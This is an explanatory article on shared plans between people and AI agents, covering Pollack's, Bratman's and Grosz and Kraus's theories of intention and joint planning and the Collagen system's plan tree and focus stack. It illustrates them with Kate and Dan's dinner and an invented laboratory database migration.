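# Shared plans between people and AI systems: recording agreed goals and steps

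## What is a shared plan, and why write it down?

Two or more parties have a shared plan when they have agreed on a goal and on at least part of the way to reach it, and have committed to both. People form shared plans when they cook a meal together, move house or write a paper with a colleague. Since the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to build computer systems that can take part in such plans as partners. A plan record is the written or stored representation of a shared plan. It usually holds the goal, the steps, who does each step, and what has happened so far. It may be a checklist in a text file or a data structure inside a program.

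In an invented example, a laboratory keeps its equipment bookings in a spreadsheet, and the manager wants them in a database. She gives the job to an AI agent, a program that can open files and run commands by itself. She and the agent agree on five steps and one rule, that nobody may alter the original spreadsheet.

1. The agent copies the sheet.
2. The agent removes duplicate bookings from the copy.
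3. The manager checks the removals.
4. The agent loads the cleaned copy into the database.
5. The agent notifies the staff.

Suppose the two never had this conversation and each planned alone. The manager's plan is to hand over the sheet, wait for the notice and start using the database. The agent's plan is to copy, clean, load and notify. Each plan makes sense by itself. But the sheet has two rows for the same microscope at ten on Tuesday, one under "Chen" and one under "Chen, L.", who are different people sharing the session. The agent deletes one row as a duplicate. The manager would have caught the mistake at a glance, but she didn't know she needed to look, so the unchecked data goes into the database.

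Adding the check to only one of the private plans does not fix this. If only the agent's plan contains a pause for the check, the job stops after the second step and both parties wait. If only the manager plans to look over the removals, the agent loads the data before she gets to it. In *Plans for Discourse*, Grosz and Sidner (1988) illustrate the general point with two children, one with blue blocks and one with green, who decide to build a tower of both colours. The children have a joint plan that contains actions by each of them, rather than one child's plan for a blue tower with gaps added to the other's plan for a green tower with gaps in the right places.

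In the laboratory, the manager may not be able to give complete orders. The agent may be the one that has gone through all the rows and found doubtful cases, so the proposal for a check could well come from the agent. Earlier work on conversation between people and programs roughly assumed that one party had the wishes and the other worked out what they were and carried them out. Grosz and Sidner called this the master-slave assumption and rejected it, because two parties often develop a plan together as they talk.

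### Goals, recipes, intentions and plans

A goal is the outcome the parties want to bring about. Here, the goal is for every genuine booking to be in the database exactly once and for the old sheet to be intact. A recipe is a set of sub-actions and constraints, and carrying out the sub-actions under those constraints amounts to doing a larger action. The term comes from *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996). Knowing a recipe does not commit anyone to carrying it out.

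An intention carries a commitment. The manager may want most of all to go home early on Thursday and still intend to stay and check the removals. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) built a theory of intention on this commitment, in which intentions function as parts of larger plans. The theory of shared plans rests on the orthodox view that an intention is a mental state which explains action. On a rival view that descends from Elizabeth Anscombe, someone who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday is already in the process of visiting it, and there is no further mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) entry raises the case of a walker who intends to take the shortest way home but has taken a wrong turn. It is hard to say how her walking still aims at the shortest route without mentioning what she intends, a difficulty the orthodox view avoids.

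"Plan" itself is ambiguous. It can mean an abstract structure, such as a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a desired one. Or it can mean the state of mind of someone who has a plan. Pollack (1986), in *A Model of Plan Inference*, separated these senses and argued that a system which tries to understand a person needs the mental one. On her account, a person has a plan to do something when she holds four attitudes:

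- she believes that certain actions together would amount to doing it;
- she believes that she can perform each of them;
- she intends to perform each of them;
- she intends to do the larger thing by performing them.

None of these beliefs has to be true for someone to have a plan. In Pollack's example, a caller wants to know how Kathy is feeling and plans to ring the hospital and ask for her room. If Kathy has already gone home, the caller still has a plan, but it will fail.

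A plan can therefore go wrong in at least two ways, and Pollack showed that a helpful answer depends on which. A user of an old mail system wants to keep Tom from reading her mail file, and asks how to set its permissions so that only faculty can read it. If no such setting exists, the action is impossible, and a useful reply suggests another way, such as a password-protected directory. If the setting exists but Tom is the system manager, she can set the permissions, but Tom can still read the file because permissions don't restrict him. The laboratory's plan could fail in either way. An expired database password would make the load impossible. A rule that treats any two rows with the same instrument and hour as duplicates would be easy to carry out, but it would delete rows belonging to Chen's colleague. The list of five steps doesn't show either fault, because both are mistaken beliefs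 about the steps.

### What an intention settles, and what it leaves open

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons to form intentions about next week instead of deciding on the day. Deliberation takes time and effort, so an agent that left every decision to the last moment would often decide badly. People also need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. An intention settles a question in advance, so further planning can start from the answer.

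Bratman's own example is a flight home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Once he has settled on it, his wife can plan to meet him. He also has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport, and his other plans narrow the options. He is seeing an old friend in the afternoon, so he can't take the afternoon limousine and only has to compare a cab with a bus. The intention has to be fairly stable, because nobody could rely on it if he reconsidered it every hour. In the laboratory, the manager's decision to check the removals on Thursday afternoon lets her turn down a meeting at that time and lets the agent schedule the load for Thursday evening, without either having to ask again whether the check will happen.

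Most plans are partial when people adopt them, for good reason. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman points to limits on how much people can work out in advance and on what they know at the time. Someone who plans to visit her sister in Boston next month buys the airline ticket now and leaves the route from the airport to the house for later. The gap is harmless if she fills it in time. Otherwise, her plan is defective by its own standard, because she intends an end without having settled on a means.

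A plan has more gaps when two parties share it. Grosz and Kraus describe Kate and Dan, who agree to make dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs without having chosen a recipe. Dan does not need to know how she will make them, but they cannot both use the same pan at once, so each has to watch for conflicts and tell the other about them. They do both need to know how they will make the dessert. A plan may even begin with only a way to find out how to do the task, as when Kate buys a bicycle in a box with assembly instructions inside.

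The laboratory's five steps have a gap of this sort. "Remove duplicate bookings" does not define what counts as a duplicate, so the manager and the agent could both accept the wording with different rules in mind. Expecting them to close every such gap before starting would be unreasonable, since the agent may have to read the sheet to find out which cases are hard. But they do need to notice that the question is open and answer it before the load.

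### What writing it down adds

Two people can each know something without being able to act on it together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* entry gives an example in which every student comes to class knowing that the instructor will be late, but none of them need know that the others know. Similarly, the manager may know that the check comes before the load, and the agent's instructions may put them in the same order, but she may still hesitate to leave her desk because she can't tell whether the agent will wait for her. Joint action calls for mutual belief, in which each party believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on.

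Nobody works through every level of the "and so on" before meeting a friend at a museum. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on common ground, calculates that two people who stopped at the fourth level would have to verify 30 separate statements. For ten people, the total passes 11,000. In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis proposed a way to avoid this. The two friends' spoken agreement to meet is the shared basis for their belief. Each has information that the agreement took place. The agreement indicates to each that they both have this information, and that they expect to meet. From those three conditions, either friend can derive as many levels as needed.

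A plan record can serve as such a basis. If the five steps are in a file that the manager has open, and she knows that the agent's input includes the same file, she has reason to rely on the pause before the load. A file that the agent keeps in a folder she never opens gives her no such reason, even if it is accurate. A record's value for coordination therefore depends on its contents, where it is kept, and who knows that the other has seen it.

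A record also helps when work stops and starts again. *COLLAGEN* (Rich, Sidner and Lesh, 2000) describes a system whose software agents keep a running record of the user's goals and steps. In one sample session, the user goes to lunch in the middle of a job with a graphical design tool, comes back and asks where they were. The agent replies that the user is defining an expression for column 1, as part of making a logic table. It can name both the step and the larger purpose because the record links them. Rich and colleagues wanted every interface to answer such questions, including who should do a step, what comes next, and why somebody did or did not do something.

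Writing a plan down is probably more important with an AI agent than with a colleague. The *Common ground* entry observes that chatbots lack the personal history people draw on when they refer to past events, and that this limits the common ground people can build with them. An agent that starts a new session can use last week's agreement only if a program has saved it and supplied it again.

Rich and colleagues note that collaborators spend effort on communicating and on keeping track of where things stand. A request that takes one step and half a minute to undo hardly justifies the effort of keeping a record. The bookings job does justify it, because it runs over several days, passes from one party to the other and back, and ends in a database that other people depend on.

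### Agreement, record and source of behaviour

A written record can differ from the agreement. Suppose the manager says in a call that cancelled bookings should stay out of the database, and the agent accepts, but neither changes the file. The record is now missing something they agreed on. If the agent adds a sixth line, "archive the old sheet", and the manager doesn't reopen the file, the record contains a step they never agreed on. Even a careful record leaves things out. Rich and colleagues call the structure in which their system stores a plan an incomplete encoding of what user and agent share.

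Behaviour can depart from both. What the manager does on Thursday depends on her beliefs, intentions and habits, and on how tired she is. She may tick off the check without opening the list of removals. Bratman also allows that people who share an intention can have different reasons for taking part, so even full agreement on the steps doesn't show why each party takes part or what would make it stop.

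An agent's behaviour can differ from its plan because of how the agent works. Many of today's agents run on a large language model, a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and complete tasks. A program turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop. The program gives the model the request and a description of the tools it may use. The model outputs a command, for example to copy a file, and the program executes the command and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer instead of a command.

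No programmer wrote a rule into the model that a load must wait for a check. Training adjusted a very large number of numerical parameters, and the model's output depends on those parameters and its input text, so its behaviour is called learned rather than specified. In the Collagen system, by contrast, designers wrote recipes in a special language, and the recipe for recording a television programme explicitly requires displaying the schedule before adding the programme. Grosz and Kraus likewise offered their theory as a specification for people who design agents. An agent that meets the specification is committed to its partner's success because somebody built in that commitment. A language model receives the agreed plan as more input text, and people have to test how firmly that text governs its next command.

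### From mental states to plan modes

The theory of shared plans grew out of research on how programs could follow a conversation. In 1986 Pollack shifted attention from lists of actions to the beliefs and intentions of the person who has the plan. Grosz and Sidner extended her definition to two agents in a 1988 report, later published as a book chapter in 1990, and called the result a SharedPlan. By 1996 Grosz and Kraus had found three faults in this definition: it assumed that every joint action breaks down directly into actions by single agents, it did not account for a party's commitment to its partner's success, and it could not properly describe agents who only partly know how to carry out an action. Their revised theory, the mature form of SharedPlans, defines a shared plan by the individual beliefs and intentions of the participants. Collagen, which Rich and colleagues developed at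 Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories, put part of the theory into working prototypes that helped people set up a video recorder or learn to start a gas turbine. Several agents that run on language models now offer a plan mode, in which the agent proposes a plan for the user to review before it acts.

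## What must two parties believe and intend to have a shared plan?

In Grosz and Kraus's theory, Kate and Dan's agreement to make dinner is a shared plan because of the beliefs and intentions each person holds, with no further state belonging to the pair. The philosopher John Searle had argued in 1990 that joint action also requires a "we-intention" toward the group's action, which does not reduce to ordinary individual intentions.

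Grosz and Kraus had a practical reason to avoid group mental states, besides the philosophical problems with them. If collaboration depended on such a state, designers would apparently have to develop all potential collaborators together. The laboratory manager and her booking agent, for example, can collaborate although nobody designed them as a pair. A theory that uses only individual attitudes lets a designer work on one agent at a time, and the agent can use the same attitudes when it works alone.

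In outline, the theory has three requirements. The parties must mutually believe in a recipe, which may be incomplete. Each must intend that the joint action take place and that the others succeed in their parts. Somebody must also have a plan for each part, either an individual plan or another shared one. The full definitions are much longer, mostly because they repair faults in the first version.

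### What the first version could not describe

Grosz and Sidner's 1990 definition cannot fully describe the dessert, which Kate and Dan make together as one part of a larger joint action. The definition breaks every joint action down directly into things one person does, such as chopping nuts, so it does not allow one shared plan to contain another.

The earlier definition's last clause required each performer to intend his own action as a contribution to the group's action. This explains why Dan makes the lasagna, since he intends it to help make dinner, but it gives Kate no reason to leave the lasagna pan free for him. Grosz and Kraus concluded that the clause had seemed to work only because the plans in the earlier paper had a single level of sub-actions.

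Kate has no recipe yet for her mushroom puffs, so the plan to make them is incomplete. Grosz and Sidner called an incomplete shared plan a SharedPlan*, but they never specified in detail what people believe and intend when they have one. This was a serious omission, because groups usually don't have a complete plan until they have already done some of the work.

### Intending to and intending that

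The revised theory uses two kinds of intention. One, the intention-to, is a commitment to perform an action oneself. Kate can intend to make the appetizer, but she cannot, in this sense, intend to make Dan's lasagna.

An intention-to requires more for a complex action than for a basic one. A basic action is one that an agent can simply do when the circumstances are right. To intend a basic action, Kate has to be committed to doing it and believe that she can. Making mushroom puffs is a complex action, so she also needs a plan. A complete plan breaks the action down into basic actions. If her plan is incomplete, she needs a complete plan for filling it in.

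To meet this second requirement, she only has to know some way of finding a recipe and be committed to finding one. Her plan might be to call her mother, look in a cookbook, or choose between the two later. Someone who has no idea where to begin does not yet intend to make mushroom puffs, however much she would like to.

Grosz and Kraus also require an agent to believe that it can succeed at whatever it intends to do. They acknowledge that this is too strong, since people often intend to do things they aren't sure they can do. They would have preferred to require only that success seem likely enough, but they had not found a suitable computational model of likelihood.

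An intention-that is a commitment that something come about. Suppose Kate and Dan are making a cake for dessert, and Dan is responsible for whipping the cream, chopping the nuts and preparing the egg whites for the icing. Kate intends that he be able to do these things, so she does not ask him to plant the vegetable garden at the same time, leaves the mixer free when he needs it, and talks the problem over with him if the egg whites won't whip. She does not normally work out how to chop the nuts. Whether Dan works on the cake or watches the evening news depends on how he weighs his own intentions and desires.

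An intention-that differs from an intention-to, even when the intention-to is to bring about the same state of affairs. Kate can intend that Dan's lasagna turn out well without knowing how to make lasagna. She lacks the knowledge to plan the cooking, and she may have nothing to do except avoid interfering.

Each kind of intention also has a potential form, for something an agent is considering but has not yet weighed against its existing intentions. When Kate finds a promising recipe, she acquires potential intentions to carry out its steps. If she and Dan agree that somebody should set the table but haven't decided who, each has a potential intention that one of them do it. Potential intentions lead the agent to deliberate, then either adopt them as real intentions or drop them.

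Grosz and Kraus define intention-to in terms of belief, commitment and plans. They leave intention-that undefined and use axioms to describe how it interacts with other attitudes. The conflict axiom says that if an agent believes two things conflict, it does not intend both. This holds for two intentions-to, two intentions-that, or one of each. For example, if Kate believes that playing basketball at seven conflicts with making dinner with Dan at seven, she cannot both intend to play and intend that they make dinner. The axiom does not apply if she is unaware of the conflict.

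Other axioms lead agents to help each other. Suppose Kate intends that Dan be able to make the main course but does not believe that he will be able to. If she thinks of something she could do about it, such as picking up his child from day care or calling Jon to do so, she acquires a potential intention to do it. Another axiom covers help that reduces the helper's own effort. Dan, who is already chopping onions for his sauce, considers chopping one more for Kate if he believes this would make the whole dinner sufficiently less work for him than leaving it to her. In each case, the intention is only potential because the helper may have more pressing things to do.

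### The full shared plan, clause by clause

Grosz and Kraus write out the complete plan for one dinner. It is 17:00 on 8 May. Kate and Dan are going to cook at Dan's house between 19:00 and 21:00, because they want to entertain their friends Joan and Max. The appetizer takes the first half hour, the main course the second, and the dessert the last hour. They have to cook indoors, and their recipe for the dinner requires Dan's kitchen to be clean.

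The definition begins with commitment to the dinner as a whole. For Kate, the clause reads as follows, with the times spelled out:

```
MB( {K, D},
    Int.Th( K,
            Do( {K, D}, md, 8 May 19:00-21:00, constr(C_md) ),
            8 May 17:00,
            8 May 19:00-21:00,
            C_md ),
    8 May 17:00 )
```

K and D are Kate and Dan, MB stands for mutual belief, and Int.Th stands for intention-that. The Do expression describes what Kate intends, which is that she and Dan make dinner (md) in the given two hours and under the given constraints. C_md is the context of the action, which includes those constraints and Kate's reason for making dinner. The time in the last line is when they hold the mutual belief, and the earlier 17:00 is when Kate has the intention.

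In English, the clause reads "At five o'clock on 8 May, Kate and Dan mutually believe that Kate now intends that the two of them make dinner together, indoors, between seven and nine this evening." A matching clause, with D in place of the single K, covers Dan's intention. Each clause states only a belief about an intention. The intention itself follows from an axiom that agents hold the intentions-that they believe they hold.

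The context can differ between the two, since Kate might be cooking because she is hungry and Dan because he wants company.

The next clause is about the recipe. Kate and Dan mutually believe that an appetizer, a main course and a dessert, made at those times and in a clean kitchen, together make up the dinner they have in mind.

The remaining clauses deal with each part of the recipe in turn. For the appetizer, they require the following:

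- Kate intends to make it, and the two of them mutually believe that she does.
- There is a particular recipe by which Kate has a complete individual plan to make it.
- The two mutually believe that there is some recipe by which Kate can make it and has a complete plan to do so.
- The two mutually believe that Dan intends that Kate be able to make it.

The clauses for the lasagna are the same with the names exchanged. Neither Kate nor Dan can intend to make the dessert, because making it takes both of them. Instead, they have another full shared plan for it, with its own recipe, performers and commitments. If part of making the dessert were also a joint action, it would have its own shared plan. The nesting ends at basic actions, each of which has a single performer, either Kate or Dan, who intends to do it.

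The second and third conditions for the appetizer differ in whether "there is a recipe" falls outside or inside a belief, which in logic is a difference in the scope of a quantifier. In the second condition, it falls outside anyone's beliefs, so Kate's plan uses a specific recipe that she has chosen. In the third, it falls inside the mutual belief, so Dan believes that some suitable recipe exists and that Kate has a plan for using it, but he may not know which recipe it is. This allows partners to rely on each other without learning each other's jobs.

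To be confident in Kate, Dan has to believe both that she can make the appetizer and that she thinks she can. He could believe either without the other. He might think she is a better cook than she realises, in which case she may not be planning to make the appetizer. Or he might think she is sure of herself but has a recipe that won't work.

As a result, the plan can be complete even if nobody knows all of it. Kate may not know how to make the lasagna, and Dan may not know how to make the appetizer. They still have a full shared plan as a pair, though neither has it individually.

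In the laboratory, the manager and the agent would both have to intend that the bookings end up in the database, and mutually believe in the five steps. The agent would intend to remove the duplicates, and the manager would intend that it be able to. For the third step, the manager would intend to check the removals, and the agent would intend that she be able to. An agent that meets the definition cannot knowingly overwrite the only list of removals before she has seen it, even though none of the five steps mentions keeping that list.

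### The lasagna pan and the mushrooms

Suppose Kate and Dan own one lasagna pan, and every recipe for lasagna or spinach squares needs it. Dan intends to make lasagna, and Kate knows this and intends that he be able to. While looking for an appetizer, she thinks of spinach squares and forms a potential intention to make them, which she has to weigh against her existing intentions before adopting it. She sees that if she uses the pan, Dan can't, so by the conflict axiom she cannot intend to make spinach squares and also intend that Dan be able to make lasagna.

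The axiom does not determine which of the two she drops. In Grosz and Kraus's version, she gives up the spinach squares and starts to consider mushroom puffs, so her plan for the appetizer stays incomplete for now.

The case also shows why the definition needs a separate commitment to Dan's part. Kate's intention that the two of them make dinner would not have stopped her from taking the pan, because she could have reasoned that Dan could make spaghetti instead and they would still have dinner. Her intention that Dan be able to make the lasagna rules this out. Grosz and Kraus note that Kate's belief about what Dan is making, combined with her commitment to the dinner, could produce the same result, but only with a more complicated way of weighing intentions.

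Suppose that Kate decides to make mushroom puffs and plans to use all the mushrooms in the house. Dan's lasagna recipe also needs mushrooms, but Kate doesn't know that, and Dan doesn't know what her recipe needs. Kate intends to make the puffs and intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna. These intentions conflict, but she doesn't believe that they do, so she doesn't violate the axiom. Dan doesn't violate it either. The clauses about ability require beliefs, which can be false, so Kate and Dan can satisfy every clause of the full shared plan at five o'clock and find out at half past seven that there are no mushrooms left.

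Grosz and Kraus considered two ways to remove this limit but judged neither practical. Each agent could work out every way its partners might do their parts and every resource they might use. This would take a lot of computation and leave very little for anyone to do. Kate, for example, would have to avoid everything that could go into any lasagna. Alternatively, the partners could keep each other informed of every detail of their plans, but this would take an enormous amount of communication.

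So they required only a minimum of shared knowledge and left designers free to add more, depending on the job. Where an undetected conflict would cause serious problems, a designer can require agents to say more about their plans, or can write recipes that list the resources partners might compete for. In the kitchen, it would be enough for every recipe to list its ingredients and for the cooks to compare lists.

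This seems a reasonable trade-off for mushrooms, but it becomes risky in the bookings example. Removing duplicates is the agent's step, so only the agent has to know how it will recognise a duplicate. The manager only has to believe that there is a method the agent can use. Both conditions can hold even if the agent deletes the row that belongs to Chen's colleague. The problem arises because the two parties have different ideas of what the step should achieve, not because a resource is in short supply, and nothing in the minimum definition would reveal the difference.

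The theory can represent the missing information as constraints. A recipe contains constraints as well as sub-actions, and the parties must mutually believe in both. If the manager and the agent include in their common recipe that two rows are duplicates only when they refer to the same person, the agent can no longer choose its matching method entirely on its own. The rule against altering the original sheet can also be a constraint. Sub-actions inherit the constraints of the larger action, so a constraint on the whole job also applies to the copying, the cleaning and the loading. The parties have to decide which details of a partner's step they can leave to the partner and which they need to settle together.

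### Plans with gaps

A shared plan can be incomplete in several ways. The group may know only part of the recipe, or none of it. Someone may have taken on a step without knowing how to do it. The group may have decided to hire someone without working out how. Or nobody may have taken on a step because the group has not yet considered it properly.

Grosz and Kraus call this a partial SharedPlan, and they count it as a shared plan only if the group also has a full shared plan for completing it. Two friends who would love to cook together some day but have no way of deciding when or what do not have a shared plan for dinner. Once they agree to look through a cookbook at six o'clock and let Dan choose if they disagree, they have a shared plan even without a recipe, because they have settled how they will get one.

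People whose plan is incomplete must still have a complete plan for filling in its gaps. Grosz and Kraus explain why for the case of a single agent. If the plan for filling in the gaps could also have gaps, the agent would need another plan for filling those in, and so on, and might never be committed to doing anything. One could stop this infinite regress by allowing gaps in the first gap-filling plan and forbidding them in the second, but this would require a special, stronger notion of intention and achieve nothing extra. It is simpler to require a complete plan for the planning and let that plan be very general, so that it may include exploring several options and choosing among them later.

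A group needs agreed procedures for choosing recipes and for deciding who does what. Suppose nobody has offered to set the table. Kate and Dan each have a potential intention that one of them set it. Once they have weighed this and adopted it as a real intention, the axioms about helping apply, and each considers setting the table or persuading the other to do it. If Dan takes it on, he intends to set the table, and Kate intends that he be able to.

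In a larger group, several members may consider the same step at once and waste effort. A designer can avoid this by having one member assign all the steps, as some systems of the time did, but then the group depends on that member. Grosz and Kraus's definition specifies what must be true once a step has a performer, but puts only loose limits on how the group chooses one.

Completing the plan and carrying it out usually overlap. Kate can start chopping before Dan has decided on a sauce. The plan can also become less complete. If Kate finds that she can't make the puffs, the group no longer has a full plan and needs another appetizer or cook. The definition of a full shared plan is mainly useful for recognizing when nothing is left to settle.

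### Collaborating and contracting out

Instead of making the noodles himself, Dan offers Tony an evening of child care in exchange for some, and Tony agrees. Tony is not a partner in the dinner, even though he supplies the noodles for it.

To contract out a step in this sense, Dan must believe that he can do something that will get Tony to make the noodles, and he must intend to do it. He must also intend that Tony be able to make the noodles, so he should be willing to help Tony find a place to hang them to dry. For the same reason, if Kate hires someone to change the oil in her car on Monday afternoon, she can't also intend to drive the car to a meeting that afternoon.

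The commitment is one-way. Tony intends to make noodles because of the evening of child care. He need not intend that Dan's lasagna succeed, or even know that there is a dinner. If Dan's oven breaks down, Tony's plan gives him no reason to offer his own. In a full shared plan, all parties intend that the whole action succeed and that the others be able to do their parts, and they do their own parts as contributions to the whole.

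Suppose the bookings agent finishes removing duplicates and produces a list of 400 removals in a file format that the manager's computer can't open. If the agent is a contractor for the second step, its work is done, and she has to deal with the file herself. If it is a collaborator, it intends that she be able to check the removals, so it will consider converting the file if it notices the problem and knows how. The five steps and the names beside them are the same in both cases, so a plan record that lists only the steps and who performs them doesn't show which arrangement the parties have.

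Bratman set out three conditions for what he called shared cooperative activity. The participants must be responsive to each other, committed to the joint activity, and committed to supporting each other in it. The first two conditions together also require that the participants' separate plans mesh. Tony's deal with Dan can go through without meeting the three conditions. Grosz and Kraus argue that agents built to their specification do meet them, even when the agents know less at the start and the actions are more complex than in Bratman's discussion.

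Commitment to the joint activity is the opening clause of the definition, shown in the notation above. Mutual support comes from each agent's intentions that its partners succeed, together with the axioms about helping. The same intentions and the conflict axiom make the agents' plans mesh, but only as far as the agents' knowledge allows, as the mushroom example showed.

The theory covers only part of responsiveness. It covers how partners adjust their intentions to each other and revise the plan when something fails, but not how they continually monitor each other's actions. For example, two people carrying a table down a staircase adjust to each other at every step. The theory helps explain what they do if the table gets stuck, but it explains little about the small adjustments before that. Grosz and Kraus put this monitoring beyond the scope of their paper and thought a future account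 should treat it as part of the interplay of planning and acting.

### Is the model too demanding?

The model looks far too elaborate to describe what people who cook together actually believe and intend. The full plan for one dinner with two cooks takes about a page of formulas, and most people could not say whether they mutually believe that there is a recipe by which their partner can make an appetizer.

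Grosz and Kraus reply that they are writing a specification for people who design agents. They drew on studies of how people collaborate, and others had used the model to explain a variety of dialogues, but they don't claim that it fully describes human collaboration. They also don't expect an agent to store the formulas and prove theorems from them. A designer can use the clauses to check that an agent won't take the pan its partner needs, however the agent works internally.

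That reply raises the question of whether anyone can build an agent to the specification. Related work gives some reason to think so. Nicholas Jennings turned a formal model from a rival theory of joint commitment into working rules for agents that managed electricity transport. But Grosz and Kraus gave only the most basic axioms for intention-that, provided no mechanism for weighing intentions against each other, and had not proved their logic sound or complete. A designer who follows them therefore has to work out much of how an agent would meet their conditions.

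The other worry is that nearly every clause of the definition includes mutual belief. Mutual belief is an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs, and no person or computer can check every level.

The theory at least limits the series to beliefs, so Kate does not have to intend that Dan intend that she intend something. A specification can require mutual belief without requiring an agent to list its levels, just as it can require a number to be even without listing all the even numbers. Grosz and Kraus do require a group to have both some means of forming mutual belief and agreed procedures for reaching consensus.

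Lewis's idea of a shared basis makes this problem manageable, but the designer of the bookings agent still has to decide which events count as such a basis. For example, the manager's reply to a message from the agent might be enough to establish that both expect the check to come before the load.

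## How does a step move from proposed to agreed to done?

In Collagen, a step changes status when the user or the agent says or does something that the other can perceive. Each can operate the same application, such as an email program, watch what the other does in it, and send the other messages. After every message and action, Collagen updates a single model of the task and the conversation about it. Rich and colleagues call this model the discourse state, and it consists mainly of a plan tree and a focus stack.

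### Plan tree and focus stack

A plan tree is a record in which each goal branches into the steps that serve it. Each entry in Collagen's tree has places for the performer, the recipe and any details the step needs, and these can stay empty until somebody fills them. The tree also stores the order of the steps and which details have to match. In the laboratory, for example, the agent must load the same file that it cleaned.

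The focus stack lists the goals the parties are currently dealing with, with the most recent on top. When a smaller goal comes up, Collagen puts it on top of the goal it serves. When the parties are finished with the smaller goal, Collagen removes it, and the larger goal is current again. Collagen needs the stack because people leave a lot out of their messages. If the manager writes "use the new one" while she and the agent are discussing the load, she probably means the new database, but during the copying she would mean the newest version of the sheet.

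### Placing each event in the plan

Collagen fits events into the tree with an algorithm by Karen Lochbaum. *A Collaborative Planning Model of Intentional Structure* (Lochbaum, 1998) starts from the idea that an agent has to relate a remark to what came before in order to understand it. The remark may start a new purpose that serves the current one, continue the current purpose, or complete it. Collagen checks actions for the same three possibilities.

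An event contributes to a purpose if it does one of five things:

- It achieves the purpose directly. For example, the purpose is to copy the sheet, and the agent copies it.
- It is a step in a recipe for the purpose. The purpose is to move all the bookings, and the agent copies the sheet.
- It identifies the recipe. The manager says, "Let's clean a copy and load that."
- It identifies who should do the job or one of its steps. The manager says, "I'll check the removals."
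- It identifies a missing detail. The manager says which database to use.

The last three don't move any bookings, but the parties can't act until they know these things.

If an event does none of the five, Collagen treats it as an interruption. If the manager asked during the cleaning whether the microscope is free on Friday, Collagen would put her question on the stack with a separate plan tree and return to the cleaning afterwards. An event can also look like an interruption because somebody left a step out of the recipe. Rich and colleagues expected this, since they assumed that an agent's knowledge of a task would never be complete.

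### Recording a television programme

In one sample session, an agent helps a user record a programme on a video recorder. Under the recipe for this task, the agent displays the recording schedule, someone adds the programme to it, and the agent reports any conflict. The recipe also requires the added programme to be the one the user wants to record.

The user begins by saying "I want to record a program." This starts a purpose, and Collagen puts it on the stack. The agent then displays the schedule. Because this is a step in the recipe, Collagen starts a smaller purpose for it under the larger one, and the same action achieves it. The agent adds, "Here is the recording schedule," which continues the smaller purpose. The discourse state now looks like this:

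```
PLAN TREE
Record a programme            in progress
    Display the schedule      done
    Add the programme         next
    Report a conflict         optional, later

FOCUS STACK (top first)
Display the schedule
Record a programme
```

The schedule is on the screen, but the goal of displaying it stays on the stack because the user may want to discuss whether it worked. In this case, the user only says "Ok."

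To choose what to do next, the agent uses Lochbaum's algorithm in reverse. Collagen lists the messages and actions that would contribute to the current purpose in any of the five ways, and ranks them. Nobody has named a programme yet, so asking for one ranks first. The agent's question starts a new purpose, which is to identify the programme. The user completes this purpose by answering "Record 'The X-Files.'" Collagen then enters the title in both the overall goal and the step of adding the programme, because the recipe requires the two to match. The agent now has everything it needs to carry out that step.

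### The states of one step

Collagen labels upcoming steps "expected" and marks them "next" when their turn comes. It labels finished goals "done" and abandoned ones "stopped". In the recording session, adding the programme was marked "next" before anyone had said which programme to add. A job that runs over several days, with one party often away, needs finer distinctions. The table shows the database load from the bookings example in seven states.

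| State | What moves the step into it | The database load |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | One party suggests the step to the other | The agent writes, "After your check, I'll load the cleaned copy" |
| Accepted | The other party shows that she understands and agrees | The manager replies, "Yes, go ahead once I've checked it" |
| Assigned | The parties settle who will do it | The agent's message named the agent, so the same reply settles this |
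| Ready | All earlier steps are done and all details are known | The manager has finished the check, and the agent has the database password |
| Started | The performer takes the first action | The agent writes the first rows to the database |
| Done | Somebody observes or reports the intended result | A comparison shows that the database matches the cleaned copy |
| Failed | The attempt ends without that result | The database refuses the connection halfway through |

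Acceptance and assignment often happen together, as they do here, but a step can be accepted without being assigned to anyone. The manager and the agent may agree that somebody should notify the staff but not decide who. Under Collagen's general rule, any participant who is capable of a step may do it unless the plan names someone. That rule suits a form in which either party can fill in the next box. It would be a bad rule for checking the removals, because the agent could review its own list of deletions and find nothing wrong, so the plan has to name the manager for that step.

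Nobody has to announce that a step is ready, since this follows from the rest of the record. The load becomes ready once the manager has marked her check as done and the agent has the password. The agent may still need permission to start. Rich and colleagues built an agent for planning air travel that had to get the user's explicit agreement before it changed anything in the application. In their sample session, the user restricts a trip to American Airlines, which leaves no possible itineraries. The agent searches the flight database, finds that adding United would help, and proposes this. It clicks the United button only after the user says "Ok," and the user then has four itineraries.

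The laboratory could work either way. The manager's reply in the table permits the agent to load the data once she finishes checking. If she wants to be asked again just before the agent loads the data, she and the agent should add that as a condition. Otherwise, she may be waiting for a question while the agent is already writing to the database.

### What counts as acceptance

*Generating, Recognizing and Communicating Intentions in Human-Computer Collaboration*, by Rich and Sidner (2007), distinguishes proposing a step from agreeing to it. Suppose the agent says to the user, "Let's do A." If the message gets through, the agent can believe that the user believes that the agent intends the two of them to do A, but it has learned nothing about what the user intends. The agent can conclude that they mutually believe that both of them intend it only when the user accepts.

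Collagen skips this stage for the user's proposals, recording mutual belief as soon as the user speaks, because most agents built with it accept every goal the user proposes. Rich and Sidner say this is not quite correct, because the agent should accept first. Collagen also cannot record that the user wants the agent to do something the agent has not agreed to do. If the manager asked a Collagen agent to load the bookings into a database it had no access to, the step would be recorded as agreed. Rich and Sidner thought they could easily fix this by adding one yes-or-no property to each entry in the tree.

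A person has to understand a proposal before they can accept it. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses the term grounding for what people do to establish that they have understood what was said. Once they have grounded a remark, it is part of their common ground, and they can build on it. How people ground a remark varies a great deal with the situation. In a face-to-face conversation, the listener can nod or look puzzled in the middle of a sentence, but a letter writer has to wait for a reply.

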